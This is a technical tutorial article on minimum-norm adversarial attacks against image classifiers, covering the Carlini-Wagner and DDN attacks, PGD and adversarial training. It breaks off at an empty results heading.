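# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks and their use in adversarial training

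## Two ways to pose an attack, and how training uses them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a curly-coated retriever that Inception v3, a standard image network, labels a microwave after a barely visible change to the pixels. An adversarial attack is a procedure that searches for such changes. Researchers use attacks to measure how robust a model is, and they also train the model on the altered images so that it learns to classify them correctly.

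A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification, while a fixed-budget attack searches for the change within a set size limit that most increases the model's loss. The choice affects how hard the search is and how much one run reveals about the model. It may also affect what the model learns from training on the results.

### Classifiers, norms and attackers

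An image with $d$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, is a point $x$ in $[0,1]^d$. A classifier with weights $\theta$ turns that point into one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$. These scores are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the model's prediction. For an image whose true class is $y$, the useful quantity is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival:

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

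The prediction is right when $L$ is positive and wrong when it is negative. The inputs where $L$ is zero form the decision boundary, and an image's distance to that boundary is its margin.

The distance between an original image and its altered version depends on the norm used to measure it. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, its L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. For $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$ these are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. An L-infinity limit allows a small change to every pixel, while an L1 limit allows a large change to a few pixels, so radii in different norms are not comparable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual test radii are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial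 Frontiers*. None of these norms matches human perception very well, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and differentiate.

What the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights, and can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, just as training does for the weights. A black-box attacker has only partial knowledge and may, for instance, build an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call white-box security the stronger notion, but consider black-box security a reasonable goal for deployed models. The gradient-based attacks that follow all assume white-box access.

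### The two problems

The minimum-norm problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

and the fixed-budget problem is

$$\max_{\delta} J(x+\delta, y, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $J$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the true class falls. The last condition in each line keeps the result a valid image. Both versions are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as a success.

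With a linear classifier, the two attacks give perturbations that differ only in length. Take a two-pixel image with a lead of $L = 2$, where $L$ changes with the pixels at rates 3 and 4. The lead shrinks fastest in the direction $(-3, -4)$, at a rate of 5 per unit of L2 distance, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away. The highest loss within a radius of 1 is in the same direction, at distance 1, if the pixel limits do not interfere. In a deep network the boundary bends, and the nearest error and the worst error within a radius can lie in different directions or belong to different classes.

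The fixed-budget problem is the easier of the two to solve by gradient steps. A step often moves $\delta$ outside the permitted set, and the algorithm then has to project it back by replacing it with the nearest permitted point. In the fixed-budget problem, the permitted set is a ball whose shape doesn't depend on the network. Projection onto an L-infinity ball clips each coordinate to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Projection onto an L2 ball shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. Projection onto an L1 ball takes slightly more work, but an efficient algorithm exists.

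In the minimum-norm problem, the permitted set is every image the network misclassifies. Its shape depends on all the network's weights, and no formula gives the nearest point in it. Projecting $x$ exactly onto this set would already solve the problem, because the solution is the misclassified point nearest to $x$. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) add in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that the constraint is usually non-convex, so a search can settle on a misclassified image that is only locally the closest, while a nearer one exists elsewhere. Some attacks turn the constraint into a weighted penalty. The DDN attack of Rony and colleagues instead projects onto a sphere around $x$, which is easy, and adjusts the radius as it goes.

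### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. In its simplest L-infinity form it works as follows:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$.
2. Run $x+\delta$ through the model, compute the loss, and backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to each pixel.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
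4. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clip the image to valid pixel values.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

Leaving aside the clip to valid pixel values, one round is

$$\delta^{(i+1)} = \mathcal{P}\left(\delta^{(i)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x J(x+\delta^{(i)}, y, \theta)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the projection. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four rounds and stays there. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the attack descends on the negative of the loss.) Someone who only wants to know whether an error exists within the radius can stop at the first misclassification. To find the highest loss, the attack has to keep going.

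PGD finds an error quickly on an undefended model. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, report a median of three iterations on an ImageNet classifier at $\epsilon = 4/255$. They also found that PGD often falls into a cycle when the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball. The gradient keeps pointing outside the ball, projection moves each step back, and $\delta$ jumps between the same few points on the surface. If the step size is fixed and the attack uses no randomness or momentum, returning to an earlier point means the same sequence will repeat forever, so the search can safely stop. The result is that no error was found within $\epsilon$, which does not show whether the nearest error lies just past the limit or three times as far away.

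### From minimum norms to a robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a given radius. A fixed-budget attack estimates it for the one radius chosen in advance. Exact minimum norms give it for all of them. If $\delta^{\star}(x_i)$ is the smallest adversarial perturbation of the $i$-th of $N$ test inputs, then

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\|\delta^{\star}(x_i)\|_p > \epsilon\right]$$

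which is just the fraction of inputs whose margin exceeds $\epsilon$. An input that the model gets wrong from the start has a minimum norm of zero. Plotted against the radius, $\rho$ is the robustness curve.

If five test inputs have margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, only the last two remain correctly classified at radius 0.5, so robust accuracy is 40%. At radius 1.0 only the last one does, so robust accuracy is 20%. The curve of robust accuracy against radius starts at 100%, drops by 20 points at each margin and reaches zero at 1.2. The area under it equals the average margin, 0.56.

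A second model has a margin of 0.6 on all five inputs. Its robust accuracy is 100% at radius 0.5, compared with 40% for the first model, but 0% at radius 1.0, compared with 20%. Both results are correct, so a benchmark that used only one radius would miss that the ranking depends on the radius.

The ranking of real models also changes with the radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of radii with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that is the usual test at a single radius. Under L2, 17 of the defences moved by at least five places. Reversals past the standard radius seem to be rarer under L-infinity, where the same researchers found only one pair of models whose order flipped. Even so, reporting results at a single radius has been common for years. According to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020),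 12 of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one radius.

A main advantage of minimum-norm attacks is that one run gives the full curve, as Croce and Hein (2019) emphasize in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. A fixed-budget method can get the same information, but it needs several runs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a solver that can determine whether an error exists within a given radius can also find the minimum distance by binary search over the radius.

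### Why an attack only bounds the margin from above

The five-input example assumed exact margins, but an attack gives only an upper bound on each margin. If it finds a misclassified image at distance 0.55, it may have missed a closer one. If this happens for the input whose true margin is 0.4, measured robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is 60% when the true value is 40%. An empirical robustness curve therefore either matches the true curve or lies above it. Fixed-budget attacks have the same weakness, since failing to find an error within $\epsilon$ does not prove that there is none.

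For small networks, researchers can compute the gap between the distance an attack finds and the true minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this for a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known minimum-norm method, on ten images for each of the nine wrong labels. They then narrowed the distance by binary search, using Reluplex, a verifier that either proves that no error exists within a given distance or produces one. Reluplex finished in 38 of the 90 L-infinity cases. In those, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, an average gap of about 12%.

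The attack did fairly well on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best distance it had found. In these cases, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true nearest example, gradient descent found it. Small random changes to the starting point did not help much.

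Exact methods have since improved, but not enough to replace attacks. Tjeng and colleagues rewrote one MNIST classifier as a mixed-integer program and determined, for every test image, whether an adversarial example existed within an L-infinity radius of 0.1. They found one for 4.38% of the images and proved that the rest had none. But the problem is NP-hard, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes a choice between approximate bounds and complete verification, which requires more computation.

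On bigger models, a gap can be detected only by finding a better attack. Pintor and colleagues list several published claims beside the best evaluation known in 2021. The robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had fallen from 44.7% to 44.0%, and that of another from 62.5% to 59.5%. These corrections were modest and the defences held up, but most defences did not. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) attributes the apparent success of almost all defences published by then to attacks that had failed to find the true minimal perturbations.

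The bound is still useful in one direction, because more computation can only lower an empirical curve. Scionis and colleagues observe that if a new model's curve after an attack using little computation already lies below an older model's curve after an attack using much more, further attacks on the new model cannot raise its curve above the older model's.

### The attack inside the training loop

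Adversarial training puts an attack inside the learning process. Madry and colleagues gave the idea its standard form in 2017, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y, \theta) \right]$$

The inner part is the fixed-budget problem. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest loss under the current weights. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping their original labels. Each update changes the model slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch.

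Because PGD may miss the true maximum, the loss it reports is a lower bound on the worst case, as Tjeng and colleagues note. Training reduces that lower bound and can leave the worst case high. Tramèr and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be with a weak attack that takes one large gradient step. A model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by developing sharp curvature around the training images, so that a single gradient no longer points toward a harmful perturbation. Their test used an ImageNet model that earlier researchers had trained on one-step examples. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a stronger, iterative attack could reach on an ordinary model, but only 7% on the adversarially trained model, because training had largely made the attack less effective instead of removing the model's errors.

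So the choice of training examples matters, and they don't have to come from the min-max objective. If we train on the same five inputs with $\epsilon = 0.5$, PGD can move the input with margin 0.1 five times the distance to the boundary, and it may end deep inside a wrong class. A minimum-norm attack stops just past 0.1, where the true class and the wrong class are nearly tied and the cross-entropy loss is roughly 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if no other class has significant probability. For the input with margin 1.2, PGD returns an image that the model still classifies correctly, while a minimum-norm attack continues to the boundary at 1.2 unless the trainer caps the perturbation.

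Is it better to train on the nearest error or on the worst error within a radius? If the goal is robustness at one radius, PGD examples have the clearer justification, since they approximate the worst-case loss that training tries to reduce. Nearest errors show where the boundary currently lies, at a distance that varies between images, and training on them might move the boundary farther from those images, increasing the margin itself.

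## Penalty methods that weigh size against misclassification

A penalty method drops the misclassification constraint from the minimum-norm problem and adds a charge for violating it to the objective. If size means squared L2 norm and $L$ is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival, the new problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + C \max(L(x+\delta),\, 0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

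The second term falls to zero at the decision boundary. The penalty weight $C$ sets how much each unit of remaining lead counts relative to perturbation size. Gradient descent can now minimize the whole objective, because the only remaining constraint, on pixel values, is easy to handle.

The difficulty now lies in choosing $C$. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes the textbook procedure, in which the solver picks a weight, minimises the objective, and repeats with larger weights until the solution satisfies the constraint. Each weight requires a full optimisation.

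### A linear example

Suppose an image has a lead of $m$, and the gradient of $L$ has norm $g$. With a linear classifier, the boundary is then $m/g$ away, as in the earlier two-pixel example. A perturbation of length $t$ in the steepest direction that stops short of the boundary costs

$$t^2 + C(m - gt)$$

which is lowest at $t = Cg/2$. This reaches the boundary only if $Cg/2 \geq m/g$, or

$$C \geq \frac{2m}{g^2}$$

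With any smaller weight, the best solution is an image that the model still classifies correctly. The best solution stays exactly at the boundary for any larger weight, because going farther increases the size of the perturbation without reducing the penalty term.

| Lead $m$ | Gradient norm $g$ | Distance to boundary | Smallest $C$ that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

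The two images have the same lead, but the weights they need differ by a factor of 100. If $C = 1$, the perturbation for the first image reaches only halfway to the boundary, while the weight is fifty times larger than necessary for the second image.

The threshold $2m/g^2$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constrained problem, which is the rate at which the minimum squared distance grows with the lead. For the first image, the minimum squared distance is 4. Raising the lead from 4 to 4.1 increases the squared distance to about 4.2, a rate of 2 per unit of lead.

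In a deep network, the gradient changes from place to place. If the nearest adversarial perturbation is $\delta^{\star}$ and no pixel is at its limit, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = \frac{2\|\delta^{\star}\|_2}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta^{\star})\|_2}$$

The numerator is twice the margin, and the denominator is the steepness of $L$ at the nearest boundary point. An attacker knows neither before solving the problem, so they have to find the right weight by trial and error. The right weight also depends on the scale of the logits, which has nothing to do with robustness. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all predictions and distances the same but makes the right weight 100 times smaller.

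### The L-BFGS attack

The first attack of this kind comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Their attack is targeted: it looks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network assign a particular wrong label $l$. They replaced that problem with

$$\min_{r} \; c\,\|r\|_2 + J(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

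where $J$ is the network's loss for the target label, and low values mean that the network favours that label. They minimised this with L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, in a version that handles the pixel limits directly.

Here the constant $c$ multiplies the perturbation size rather than the misclassification term, so a larger $c$ gives a smaller perturbation. The paper describes a line search for the smallest $c$ whose solution has the target label. This seems backwards, because with the formula as printed, the largest $c$ that still works should give the closest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the search more neutrally, as solving the problem for several values of $c$ to find the one that gives the closest adversarial example.

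Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex. Neural network losses are not convex, so the result is an approximation. The method still found a very close adversarial example for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average root-mean-square distortion was 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 norm of about 1.6 over the 784 pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times larger, still left about half of the digits correctly classified.

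### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one. The defence had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their L2 attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without the defence. It keeps the two-term objective of the L-BFGS attack but changes the loss, the optimiser and the way it enforces pixel limits.

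Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for expressing misclassification, using 1,000 random MNIST instances. With random target classes, the attack always succeeded when the loss was cross-entropy or the difference between logits, with average L2 distances of 4.35 and 3.47 respectively. With a loss based on the target class's probability, it succeeded only 55% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner explain that a fixed weight works only if the two terms of the objective stay in proportion throughout the search. On the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target logit rises almost linearly, so the target probability follows an S-shaped curve. Near the original image that curve is almost flat, and $C$ has to be very large to move the search away from it. Closer to the boundary the curve steepens, and the same $C$ makes the size term negligible. They measured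 an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. For the probability-based loss, the average $C$ was about a million.

The attack therefore uses logits. For a target class $t$, the loss is

$$h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

and for an untargeted attack it is $h(x') = \max(L(x'), -\kappa)$. This also explains why distillation failed to stop the attack. The logits of the distilled network were so large (their absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 without distillation) that the output probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. Their gradients then rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The adversarial examples were still there, and the logits still had usable gradients.

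**The confidence parameter.** With $\kappa = 0$, the loss stops falling once the wrong class's score equals the correct class's, so the search settles at the boundary. With a positive $\kappa$, the loss keeps falling until the wrong class leads by $\kappa$. In the linear example with $m = 4$ and $g = 2$, setting $\kappa = 2$ moves the solution from distance 2 to distance 3. The result is no longer a minimum-norm example, but it is more likely to fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and found that the transfer rate rose with $\kappa$ until it was close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. When the second network was defensively distilled, reaching that rate took $\kappa = 40$. *DASH* (2025) gives 0 as the usual setting.

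**The change of variables.** Clipping each pixel to its valid range after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum, because the image they continue from is not the one they computed. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where a pixel has gone past its limit and the gradient gives no reason to come back. Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable $w$, with

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

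The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so any value of $w_i$ gives a valid pixel. For example, $w_i = 0$ gives 0.5 and $w_i = 1$ gives about 0.88. The attack can then use Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each coordinate. Adam found solutions as good as those from plain gradient descent, but much faster. The change of variables mattered less than the choice of loss. With the logit difference as the loss and the easiest target class, the average distance was 1.94 with the change of variables and 1.95 with clipping after each step.

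**The outer search.** The remaining choice is $C$. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest value that produces an adversarial example, and find it by a modified binary search:

1. Choose a starting value of $C$.
2. Minimise the objective with Adam, keeping the closest adversarial example found.
3. If there was one, lower $C$. If there was none, raise it.
4. Repeat until the search steps run out, and return the closest example from all the runs.

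In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 steps to search for $C$, with 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 iterations per image. They acknowledge that this was more than needed in most cases, since Adam came within 5% of its optimum in 1,000 iterations 92% of the time. Choosing the smallest $C$ for which the attack succeeds is only a heuristic. It gave a distance within 5% of the best available from any $C$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

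The extra computation let the L2 attack find adversarial examples at a clearly shorter distance than the best earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, its average distance for the easiest target class was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, a faster attack that treats the network as locally linear. Carlini and Wagner had to allow for rounding, because some perturbations were so small that converting the image back to 256 levels per colour could undo them.

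### L1 and L-infinity versions

The same objective can use other norms, but some of them need a different optimiser. The elastic-net attack, or EAD, of Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds an L1 term:

$$\min_{\delta} \; C\,h(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

With $\beta = 0$, this is the Carlini-Wagner objective. The L1 term favours perturbations that change few pixels, because it pushes every non-zero change towards zero with the same force, whereas a squared penalty pushes small changes only weakly.

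Chen and colleagues found that the tanh substitution doesn't work well here because the results barely change with $\beta$. They use iterative shrinkage-thresholding instead. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then moves every pixel back towards its original value by $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.01$, a pixel that has moved by 0.03 ends up 0.02 from its original value, and a pixel that has moved by 0.008 returns to its original value. The attack still needs a value for $C$.

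The L-infinity norm causes a different problem, because its gradient affects only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, descent shrinks the first change and leaves the second as it was. The second is then the largest, and the search can go back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$. They start with $\tau = 1$ and reduce it by 10% each time the attack succeeds with all changes below it.

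### How much the best weight varies

Rony and colleagues measured how much the best $C$ varies between MNIST images by running the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine search steps on each image. The best values ranged from $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005) to $2^5$ (32), though many images probably need something in between. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants from 0.01 to 100 on their MNIST network, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1 and always succeeded above 1, but the distances grew as the constant increased.

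The distribution also changes with the model. Rony and colleagues found that adversarially trained models often need a higher $C$. By its formula, the multiplier rises if training increases the margin or makes the logits less steep at the boundary, which may explain this finding. A constant that worked on an undefended model may be too small for a robust one, and an evaluator who reused it could mistake a badly tuned attack for a strong defence.

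Later users of the attack have started the search at very different values. Rony and colleagues started at 0.01. *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm* (2020) reports a starting value of 0.5, with 10 search steps of 500 iterations each. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a starting value of 10, with 10 search steps of 1,000 iterations each. The search may not recover from a poor starting value unless it is long enough.

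### What happens with only a few steps

If $C$ is too small, the attack returns no adversarial example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) notes more generally that penalty methods don't guarantee a solution that satisfies the original constraint. If $C$ is too large, the misclassification term dominates the early steps, so the search moves in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, regardless of distance, and may end at an adversarial example much farther from the original input than necessary.

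With few steps, even the correct multiplier can be too small. Take the second image from the linear example, with $g = 20$, a boundary at distance 0.2 and a multiplier of 0.02, and run plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 for 25 steps:

- With $C = 0.02$, the perturbation grows to only 0.08, less than halfway to the boundary. To cross it within 25 steps, $C$ has to be about 0.05.
- With $C = 2$, the first step jumps to 0.4, twice the distance needed. The misclassification term is now zero, and the size term shrinks the perturbation by just 2% per step. After 25 steps the length is still about 0.25.

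Adam scales its steps differently, so these numbers would not carry over exactly. The example also favours the large weight, because a linear classifier has only one sensible direction in which to perturb the input. In a deep network, a poor first step can lead towards the wrong part of the boundary, and shrinking the perturbation afterwards may not correct that.

Rony and colleagues tested how much worse the attack performs with only 100 iterations. They used either all 100 on a single $C$ or four search steps of 25 iterations each. They tuned the learning rate and starting constant by grid search for each dataset and option, which gave the short versions some help. The table gives the average L2 norm for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. Every version succeeded at least 99.4% of the time.

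| Search steps × iterations | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.47 |
| 1 × 100 | 1.59 | 0.173 | 0.99 |
| 4 × 25 | 1.74 | 0.192 | 1.58 |

On the two small datasets, the short versions gave perturbations 12% to 25% larger. On ImageNet they were two to three times larger. The short versions were also less reliable in targeted attacks. For the most difficult target class of each MNIST image, the full attack always succeeded, while the version with one constant succeeded 32% of the time and the version with four constants 70%. Trying more constants made the attack succeed in many of the difficult cases, but left too few iterations per constant to reduce the distance.

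The full search is practical for a single image. Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per instance, although they were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the attack as computationally demanding but often a stronger benchmark than a one-step method.

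Adversarial training repeats this computation for every image on every pass through the data. Rony and colleagues needed about 1,800 seconds to run the full attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using one graphics card and a small network. At that rate, one pass through the 50,000 training images would take about 25 hours, and 30 passes would take about a month. Saving the best $C$ for each image would help only partly, because the right value changes as the model becomes more robust.

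The method has had this problem from the start. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small MNIST network, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes the approach as impractical at the time because it required computationally intensive constrained optimisation in the inner loop. Shortening the attack makes it fast enough to use but gives worse training examples. When $C$ is too small, the model trains on images it already classifies correctly, and when $C$ is too large, the images lie well beyond the nearest boundary. Later minimum-norm attacks avoid the outer search, either by adjusting a radius instead of a weight, as DDN does, or by updating the weight during a single run.

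## DDN and FMN, which adjust a radius instead of a weight

A penalty weight is hard to choose because the right value depends on the image, the model and the scale of the logits. Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), introduced by Rony and colleagues, avoids the choice by keeping perturbation size out of the objective. It sets the length of the perturbation separately at each iteration and uses the gradient only for its direction. If the model misclassifies the current image, DDN makes the next perturbation slightly shorter, and otherwise slightly longer. This rule depends only on the model's predictions, so it needs no retuning when the logits grow.

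### The algorithm

DDN starts at the original image $x$ with a zero perturbation $\delta_0$ and a radius $\epsilon_0 = 1$. In an untargeted attack, iteration $k$ has six steps:

1. Backpropagate the cross-entropy loss at the current image $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ to get its gradient $g$.
2. Rescale $g$ to length $\alpha$, the step size.
3. Add it to the perturbation: $\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + g$.
4. Set the new radius to $\epsilon_k = (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1}$ if $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ is adversarial, and to $\epsilon_k = (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{k-1}$ if it is not.
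5. Project onto the sphere of that radius: $\tilde{x}_k = x + \epsilon_k \, \delta_k / \|\delta_k\|_2$.
6. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and, optionally, round it to one of the 256 levels that an 8-bit image can store.

The attack returns the closest adversarial image it found during the run, which may not be the last one. A targeted attack uses the target label and reverses the sign of $g$, so each step lowers the loss for the target class.

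**The normalised gradient.** A trained model often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the cross-entropy starts near zero and rises by several orders of magnitude during the search. The gradient changes with it. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the lead $L$ is about 0.00005 when $L = 10$ and 0.5 at the boundary, so no single learning rate suits both. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by using logits, while DDN keeps the cross-entropy and uses only the gradient's direction. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so it could outweigh the size term in a penalty objective. This isn't a problem in DDN, because the radius depends only on the model's prediction.

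DDN always rescales the perturbation to a norm of exactly $\epsilon_k$, whereas PGD's L2 projection shortens it only if it has left the ball. A gradient step usually has one component that points away from $x$ and another that runs along the sphere. Rescaling cancels the first, so the image moves across the sphere towards points where the true class has a smaller lead.

Step 5 of the printed algorithm uses $\delta_k$ to compute the projected image, but the listing never replaces $\delta_k$ with the rescaled version. An implementation should carry the rescaled version forward, because according to the paper's text each step starts from the projected image, and Pintor and colleagues describe DDN as always rescaling the perturbation. Without rescaling, $\delta$ would be about 41 long after 50 steps of a 100-step run if they all pointed the same way, and the next step of 0.5 could turn it by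 less than one degree. After rescaling to a radius of 0.5, the same step can turn it by 45 degrees.

Rony and colleagues reduce the step size $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 by cosine annealing, which lowers it slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end. In a 100-step run, $\alpha$ is about 0.86 at step 25, 0.5 at step 50 and 0.16 at step 75. Early steps are often longer than the radius, so the direction follows the latest gradient. Later, shorter steps only adjust the direction.

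The attack rounds the image to 8-bit levels before checking the model's prediction, so the result stays adversarial when saved as an 8-bit file. But rounding also makes the problem harder. A perturbation of L2 norm 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.0018. This is less than half the 1/255 spacing between levels, so rounding erases it. A perturbation of that norm can survive only if it is concentrated on fewer values.

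### A run on a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 0.5 from the image. The gradient then points in the best direction from the first step, and only the radius has to change. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and no clipping or rounding, the run goes as follows:

| Step | Radius | Misclassified? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | yes |
| 2 | 0.998 | yes |
| 14 | 0.539 | yes |
| 15 | 0.512 | yes |
| 16 | 0.486 | no |
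| 17 | 0.511 | yes |
| 33 | 0.5007 | yes |
| 35 | 0.4994 | no |
| 36 | 0.524 | yes |
| 74 | 0.50002 | yes |

The first step increases the radius because the original image is not adversarial. The radius then falls by 5% per step until step 16 takes it below 0.5. From there it alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease multiply it by

$$(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma) = 1 - \gamma^2 = 0.9975$$

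so the misclassified images get closer by a quarter of a percent every two steps. This is how a factor as coarse as 5% can locate the boundary to within about 0.1%. At step 35 both sides of the alternation have slipped below the boundary, the radius goes up twice in a row, and the search comes down again from 0.524. It doesn't improve on step 33 until step 74.

On a curved boundary, the search must also improve the direction of $\delta$. If the boundary is flat, a direction 60 degrees away from that of the nearest point meets it at twice the minimum distance, so a precise radius helps little until the direction is nearly right. Where the boundary just touches the sphere, the gradient is parallel to $\delta$. After projection, the step changes only the radius, and the search continues as in the table.

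### The norm factor and short runs

Rony and colleagues derive $\gamma$ from the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold, which is one value moved by one level, or 1/255. Because of rounding, any single-value change below 1.5/255 counts as one level. For the radius to get that low in $K$ steps,

$$\epsilon_0 (1-\gamma)^K < \frac{1.5}{255} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \gamma > 1 - \left(\frac{1.5}{255\,\epsilon_0}\right)^{1/K}$$

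With $\epsilon_0 = 1$ and $K = 100$, the right-hand side is 0.0501, which they round to 0.05.

By the same formula, a shorter run limits the radii that DDN can reach. Over 20 steps, multiplying by 0.95 each time shrinks a radius of 1 to 0.36, and multiplying by 1.05 increases it to 2.65. The first step always increases the radius when the model classifies the original correctly, so the lowest radius a 20-step run can reach is about 0.40. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues attacked, half of the images have an adversarial example within 0.133, and DDN needs about 42 steps to shrink its radius that far. For an image with a margin of 3, the attack needs 23 steps before it can succeed.

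Raising $\gamma$ widens the range but makes the final search coarser. For 20 steps the formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.23$, so each pair of steps near the boundary changes the radius by about 5% instead of 0.25%. If the typical margin is roughly known, starting near it is probably the better fix.

Software defaults can hide this problem. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, once ran DDN for 10 steps by default, with a starting radius of 1 and $\gamma = 0.05$. Ignoring the effect of clipping, such a run never tries a radius below 0.66. On the CIFAR-10 network above, it would find no error within 0.5 for any correctly classified image, so a very fragile model would look robust. Foolbox's latest documentation lists a default of 100 steps. SecML-Torch, a library for testing model security, documents a starting radius of 8/255 and a $\gamma$ that decays during the run. From 8/255, even a constant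 $\gamma$ of 0.05 takes 57 increases to reach 0.5. DDN results are therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps, the starting radius and the $\gamma$ schedule.

### Results against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool

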